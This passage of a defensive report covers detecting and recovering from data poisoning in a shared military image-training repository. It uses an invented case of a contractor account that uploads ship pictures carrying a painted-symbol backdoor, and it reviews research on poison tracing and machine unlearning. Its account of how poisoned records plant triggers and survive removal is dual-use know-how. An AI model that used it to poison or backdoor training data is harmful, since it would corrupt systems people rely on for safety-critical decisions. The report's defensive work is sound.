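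For each route, the testers' report should also state how many marked records they submitted, how they grouped them, and how many the repository accepted, detected, kept and passed into a snapshot, with the 95 percent range for the detection rate. It should name the snapshots and script versions they tested, because a new cleaning script could change the result, and list the routes they did not test, with reasons. If the cloud company put its administrators off-limits, the report should tell the programs, because those administrators can change anything in the repository.

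The testers must also account for every marked record at the end. If they remove 29 of the 30 from the copy and cannot find the last one, someone may have moved it to another system. By searching for its hash, they may find a contractor's copy of the repository that no catalog lists.

Program managers have to give their cyber test results to the official who authorises the system to operate. For a shared repository, the results should go to the authorising officials for all five programs as well as the one for the repository. Otherwise, program A's official might renew its authorisation without knowing that 30 records with false flight numbers had passed through the upload page unnoticed.

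## Recovering after a repository is found compromised

An investigation may begin with a single error. In the invented example, a patrol crew reports that program C's recognizer classified a frigate that had a painted symbol as a fishing boat. An analyst searches C's training data and finds more pictures of frigates with the same symbol and the same false label. All of them came through one account, which a contractor had used since March 10 to deliver 20,000 labelled ship pictures. The investigators will eventually learn that 500 of those pictures are poisoned, but on the first day they have found only a few, and all five programs are using models trained on the rest of the 500.

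### The first hours

The managers should first block all writes to the repository, including those from accounts nobody suspects. Otherwise the weekly cleaning job might delete pictures the investigators need, and the labelling model might keep adding labels it learned from poisoned ones. New recordings can wait in a separate holding area. The managers should also stop releasing snapshots, or another program may start training on the poisoned data that evening. They should disable the contractor's account but not delete it, because deleting it may also erase its history.

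They then copy the evidence to a system that the repository's administrators can't reach. This includes the upload logs, label histories, scripts, snapshots, training logs and model files. They also copy the crew's picture exactly as the recognizer received it, since a screenshot or compressed copy may no longer trigger the backdoor.

The next job is to find the last trusted snapshot. The managers take one on the first of every month. Snapshot 4 (March 1) is safer than snapshot 5 (April 1) because it predates the account's first upload. Snapshot 5 predates the earliest poisoned picture found so far, which dates from April 18, but it contains three weeks of pictures from the account, and the investigators may not have found all the poison. Snapshot 4 is trusted only with respect to this attack, as it still contains the 200,000 pictures with no known origin. If nobody can establish when an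 attacker first gained access, there may be no trusted snapshot.

### Listing the models and warning their owners

The investigators now need to find every model that learned from the account's pictures, directly or through another model. Suppose 13 models trace back to the invented repository:

- the five programs' current recognizers, trained on snapshot 8
- six older versions that some weapons still carry, two trained on snapshot 7 and four on snapshot 4 or earlier
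- the repository's labelling model, trained on snapshot 5
- a drone recognizer that another company adapted from program A's finished model

Nine of these were exposed to the account's pictures, and the four oldest were not. Whether the investigators can tell them apart depends on the lineage records.

| What the investigators have | Models on the recall list | Unexposed models listed | Exposed models missed |
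|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lineage | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| A download log that names programs but not snapshots | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Only the hashes of the known poisoned records | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The download log leads to twelve models, including the four unexposed ones, but misses the drone recognizer because its developers never opened the repository. Searching the training sets for known poisoned records also misses the labelling model, which trained on the account's early deliveries. A program might be able to reinstall one of the unexposed models within hours, but without lineage records, the investigators would recall its best replacement along with the others.

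Missing lineage also makes the labels slower to check. If the log recorded model versions and the exposed version of the labelling model had set 40,000 labels, annotators could review those in about 330 hours. The log in this invented example doesn't record versions, so they would have to review all 300,000 labels, which would take 2,500 hours.

The managers should warn the models' owners the same day, without waiting for proof. The warning should name the account, the dates and the affected snapshots, describe the symbol, and include the hashes of the known poisoned records. Contractors and allies with copies of the data need it too. It should go through a classified channel, because an enemy who learns of the discovery might use the backdoor before the programs can replace their models.

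Each owner then has to decide whether to withdraw the model, restrict it, retrain it or keep it in use. If program A's recognizer guides a missile that chooses its own target, A should withdraw it. If program B's recognizer only suggests contacts to an operator, B can keep using it as long as the operator checks every ship it labels a fishing boat. Both programs should retrain their recognizers in the meantime.

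Program D's model trained on only about 50 poisoned records, which may be too few to create a backdoor. Its testers could paste the symbol onto 300 pictures of frigates. If the symbol causes no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that pasting it onto such a picture causes an error less than about 1 percent of the time. Program D might then keep the model in use until its next scheduled retraining. However, this test would not reveal a second trigger or show how well the symbol works when painted on a real ship.

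### Tracing poison from a wrong answer

A few known examples will seldom lead investigators to the rest if the poison is harder to see than a painted symbol. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for tracing one misclassified input back to the training records responsible. It groups the training records by their effect on the model's parameters, then uses a quick approximation to remove a group's influence from the model. If the wrong answer persists, that group probably wasn't responsible, and the method sets it aside. It repeats this with smaller groups until only the responsible records remain.

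In tests on image and malware classifiers, the method achieved more than 98.4 percent precision (the share of records identified as poisoned that were poisoned) and 96.8 percent recall (the share of poisoned records that it found). The tests covered six kinds of attack, three of which left every label correct. At those rates, investigators of the hypothetical repository would find 484 of the 500 poisoned records and misidentify about 8 clean ones as poisoned. The screening example, which did not start from a wrong answer, produced more than 10,000 flags.

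These results depend on investigators having the model, all its training data and the exact input it got wrong, which a weapon program may not have. A missile destroys its camera when it hits, and people may not notice when a recognizer misses a frigate. Programs therefore need to save the pictures their recognizers receive. The method also traces only the attack behind the observed mistake, so a second backdoor in the same model would remain. Investigators still need provenance logs to find out who supplied the records it identifies.

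An older technique, the influence function, estimates how much each training record contributed to an answer. When Shan and colleagues tried it on a simple backdoor in a small image model, precision and recall were both below 69 percent. On a larger dataset, it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. They attribute its poor performance to poisoned records working as a group, with each contributing too little to measure well. *Delta-Influence* (2024) tested a newer influence-function method against two attacks that change labels and one that doesn't.

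Other researchers trace poison to a contributor instead of a record. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without sharing their data, as allies might prefer. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposed the first method for identifying which parties had poisoned such a model. It found that existing defenses used during training often had limited success when many parties were malicious or the parties' data differed greatly. Allies with different sensors and patrol areas would have very different data.

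### Deleting the known records or the whole upload

Once the investigators have a list of poisoned records, the obvious step is to delete them and retrain. This works only if they have found enough of them. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that any poison left in the training data can put the backdoor into the new model. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) uses γ for the share of manipulated records that someone has identified. If a program draws a share s of a repository with P poisoned records, its new training set will contain, on average,

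s(1 − γ)P

of them. Suppose again that a backdoor needs about 100 poisoned records. With P = 500, program A (s = 0.6) is safe only if the investigators have found more than two-thirds of the poison. Program B needs them to have found more than half, and program C more than a fifth. If they found 484, A would retain about 10, probably too few for a backdoor but enough to corrupt a rare class.

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1 percent of the training data, then retrained without the records they treated as identified. Removing 80 percent of the manipulated records was not enough to undo the harm. In the invented repository, an attack on that scale would involve 10,000 records, and removing 80 percent would leave 2,000.

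The alternative is to delete the whole upload, which makes up only 2 percent of the repository. This removes all 500 poisoned records, identified or not, but also 19,500 clean pictures. Since all 20,000 show ships, the repository loses a fifth of its ship pictures, and the loss could be worse for rare classes. If 240 of the repository's 600 pictures of a missile boat were in the upload, that class would lose 40 percent of its pictures.

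To recover some of these pictures, the managers should quarantine the upload instead of destroying it, then compare each of the 240 missile boat pictures with the original recording. At ten minutes a picture, this would take 40 hours. Relabelling all 20,000 pictures would take about 170 hours and should expose the frigates labelled as fishing boats, but not alterations invisible to the eye.

Deleting the upload is enough only if the account could do nothing but add pictures. If the attacker had used the import account, which can overwrite every label, any label could be false, and the managers would have to restore a snapshot from before the attack.

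If the repository has gained 60,000 pictures since snapshot 4, restoring that snapshot removes all of them, while deleting the upload removes only 20,000. The 40,000 pictures from other accounts can be added back after checks, along with any label corrections made since March.

| Remedy | What the investigators must know | Pictures lost at first | Poison that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the known poisoned records | Nearly all the poisoned records | Up to 500 | Any they missed |
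| Retrain without the whole upload | The account, and the limits of its access | 20,000 | Poison from other accounts |
| Retrain from snapshot 4 | When the attack could have begun | 60,000 | Poison from before March |
| Unlearn the poison | At least some of the poison, or similar examples | None for the retained data | Part of the backdoor |

For the invented repository, retraining without the upload is the best choice, provided the logs confirm the account's limits. Retraining must also start from a clean base model, not the poisoned recognizer.

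### Unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen records from a finished model without training it again. In the notation of *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), slightly simplified, D is the full training set, D_f the part to forget and D_r the rest. Training on D produced a model with parameters θ₀, and retraining on D_r alone would produce θ_r. An unlearning method U should give

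U(θ₀, D_f, D_r) ≈ θ_r,

meaning that the two models behave alike, at a much lower computing cost than retraining.

Unlearning would save the most time with a big base model. A recognizer trained on 250,000 pictures probably takes days at most to retrain, and testing and installing the new version may take longer. Program C would have to test an unlearned model too, so unlearning might save it very little time.

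One form of unlearning gives an exact result, but developers must prepare for it before the first training run. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, describes a method called SISA, which splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, as the voting defense does. To forget a record, developers retrain only the model for its shard. If the invented repository's data were split randomly into 50 shards, the 500 poisoned records would almost certainly reach all of them, and developers would have to retrain every model. If the managers kept each account's uploads together, the contractor's 20,000 pictures could fit in a single shard, and developers would need to redo only 2 percent of the training.

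Most other methods are approximate. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of them under generous conditions. They gave each method a full list of the poisoned records and up to 10 percent of the computing used for the original training. The poison made up 1.5 to 2.5 percent of a set of 50,000 small photographs or 25,000 film reviews. None of the methods removed every kind of poison.

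The results were best when the poison had lowered the model's overall accuracy. In one test, 1,250 poisoned photographs had cut accuracy to 69.6 percent. Further training on the clean photographs raised it to 86.7 percent, close to the 89.2 percent of a retrained model. Another method, which retrained only the model's last layers, instead lowered accuracy from 69.6 to 43.3 percent. Further training usually failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs.

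Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned records move a model's parameters further than ordinary records do, so undoing the change takes more steps. The poisoned records also seem to move the parameters in a direction that clean data hardly affects. If v is the change caused by the poison and g is an update from clean data, then g · v ≈ 0, so training on more clean data does little to reverse v. For example, pictures of ordinary frigates never show the painted symbol, so training on them hardly changes how the model responds to it.

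The same experiments revealed a problem with how developers check unlearning. The usual test uses a model's errors to infer whether a given record was in its training data, and most of the eight methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive test. They had added faint random noise to some training records, and the model still showed traces of that noise after every method. A program office should therefore test the model with the trigger rather than accept the usual test as proof that a contractor has removed a backdoor.

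*MUBox* (2025) tried to remove the effects of 2,500 or 5,000 known poisoned records from a model trained on the same collection of small photographs. Its results were also uneven, varying with the type of attack and the settings. One method that worked with 2,500 false labels lost accuracy with 5,000.

Unlearning can do better than retraining when investigators know only part of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a BadNets backdoor with only 10 percent of the poisoned records identified. The method weakens parameters that matter much more to the known poison than to the other data. Since all the poisoned records share a trigger, weakening the response to some of them can weaken it for the rest. However, Selective Synaptic Dampening was one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues found inadequate against other attacks, so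 the result may not extend beyond simple triggers. Schoepf and Foster improved the method, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percent.

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) helps explain these conflicting results. It classifies each case by the share of bad records discovered and by how regular the corruption is, from scattered labelling mistakes to a trigger repeated in every picture. Earlier methods worked only for some combinations, and the paper presents its method as the first to perform strongly across all of them.

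A program that bought a finished model may have no training data at all. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, designed a method for this case. It needs a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption, such as frigates with the symbol pasted on and the label "fishing boat". Training the model briefly on these examples strengthens the backdoor and changes the parameters from θ₀ to θ₁. The method then moves the parameters the opposite way:

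θ_new = θ₀ − α(θ₁ − θ₀),

where α sets the size of the correction. Mozafari and colleagues report that this nearly eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy. The company with the drone recognizer could try it as soon as the warning described the symbol. It would be less useful against a trigger that nobody had identified.

With results this mixed, unlearning is best used as a temporary repair while a program retrains its model.

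### When no clean replacement exists

A commander may need a recognizer before a clean one is ready. Suppose program B's recognizer is on a warship escorting tankers, retraining and testing will take six weeks, and no older version works with the ship's cameras. In these invented conditions, the recognizer identifies 95 of every 100 hostile ships, while lookouts alone identify 70. The backdoor works on 90 percent of hostile ships that carry the symbol. If a share s of hostile ships carry it, the recognizer will identify

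95(1 − 0.9s)

of every 100. This is more than 70 as long as s is below about 29 percent, so switching off the recognizer could make the ship less safe.

But the average can mislead, because the enemy chooses when to use the symbol. The enemy may put it on no ships for five weeks and then on every ship in one raid. The commander would do better to keep the recognizer on and have lookouts check every contact it labels a fishing boat. This is practical if there are ten fishing boats a day, but perhaps not if there are a thousand.

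The commander also needs to know which way the backdoor changes the recognizer's answer. If it makes fishing boats look like frigates, the ship might fire on civilians, so automatic firing should stop even if the recognizer is right about most contacts. The warning should describe the trigger, the false answer and how sure the investigators are that there isn't another backdoor, because calling the model "suspect" is of little use in deciding whether to stop automatic firing.

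### The proposed reporting program

A bill in Congress could limit the commander's choice. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a single program for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Department of Defense. An official would receive the reports and decide whether each needed a local, program-level or department-wide response. A department-wide response would require a written plan and confirmation that any measures in it were in place "before continued operational use".

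The committee's text of May 2026 makes no exception for combat. Read strictly, it could require the warship to switch off its recognizer until the department approved a plan. But the plan might require only that lookouts check every fishing boat, which the crew could start at once. The rule would not apply if the official classed the case as program-level, though a repository that feeds five programs would be a strong candidate for a department-wide response.

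The bill does not mention data poisoning. It defines an incident by what an AI system does, such as causing unintended harm or performing much worse than it should. A dormant backdoor has not yet caused any such behavior, but it would probably count as a vulnerability, which the bill defines as an exploitable weakness in an AI system or "related component". The bill does not specify whether a training repository is such a component.

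The program would help with several of the steps above by providing a way to get logs and model information quickly and by protecting people who report problems in good faith, including subcontractors at any tier. An annotator who noticed strange labels could alert one official, who could then warn all five programs. But the official could not warn the owner of a drone recognizer if no record connected the recognizer to the repository.

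Two other sections of the bill could affect recovery. Section 1502 would have the department name one official accountable for the security of its networks, and that person might not be the official in charge of AI incidents. Section 1513, which is unrelated to Section 1513 of the 2026 act, calls for rules on the rapid revalidation of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Such rules could shorten the six weeks program B needs.

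The committee approved the bill, including the reporting program, by 44 votes to 12 on June 4, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's version on July 14, and the full House passed its version on July 22. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, gives the House vote as 216 to 212. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives it as 219 to 206 and lists the reporting program among the bill's provisions.

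In November, Senator Tim Kaine expected the defense act and the defense spending bill to "get resolved at the same time," according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (November 17, 2026) described both bills' future as uncertain. The reporting program was therefore still a proposal in mid-November. If Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.
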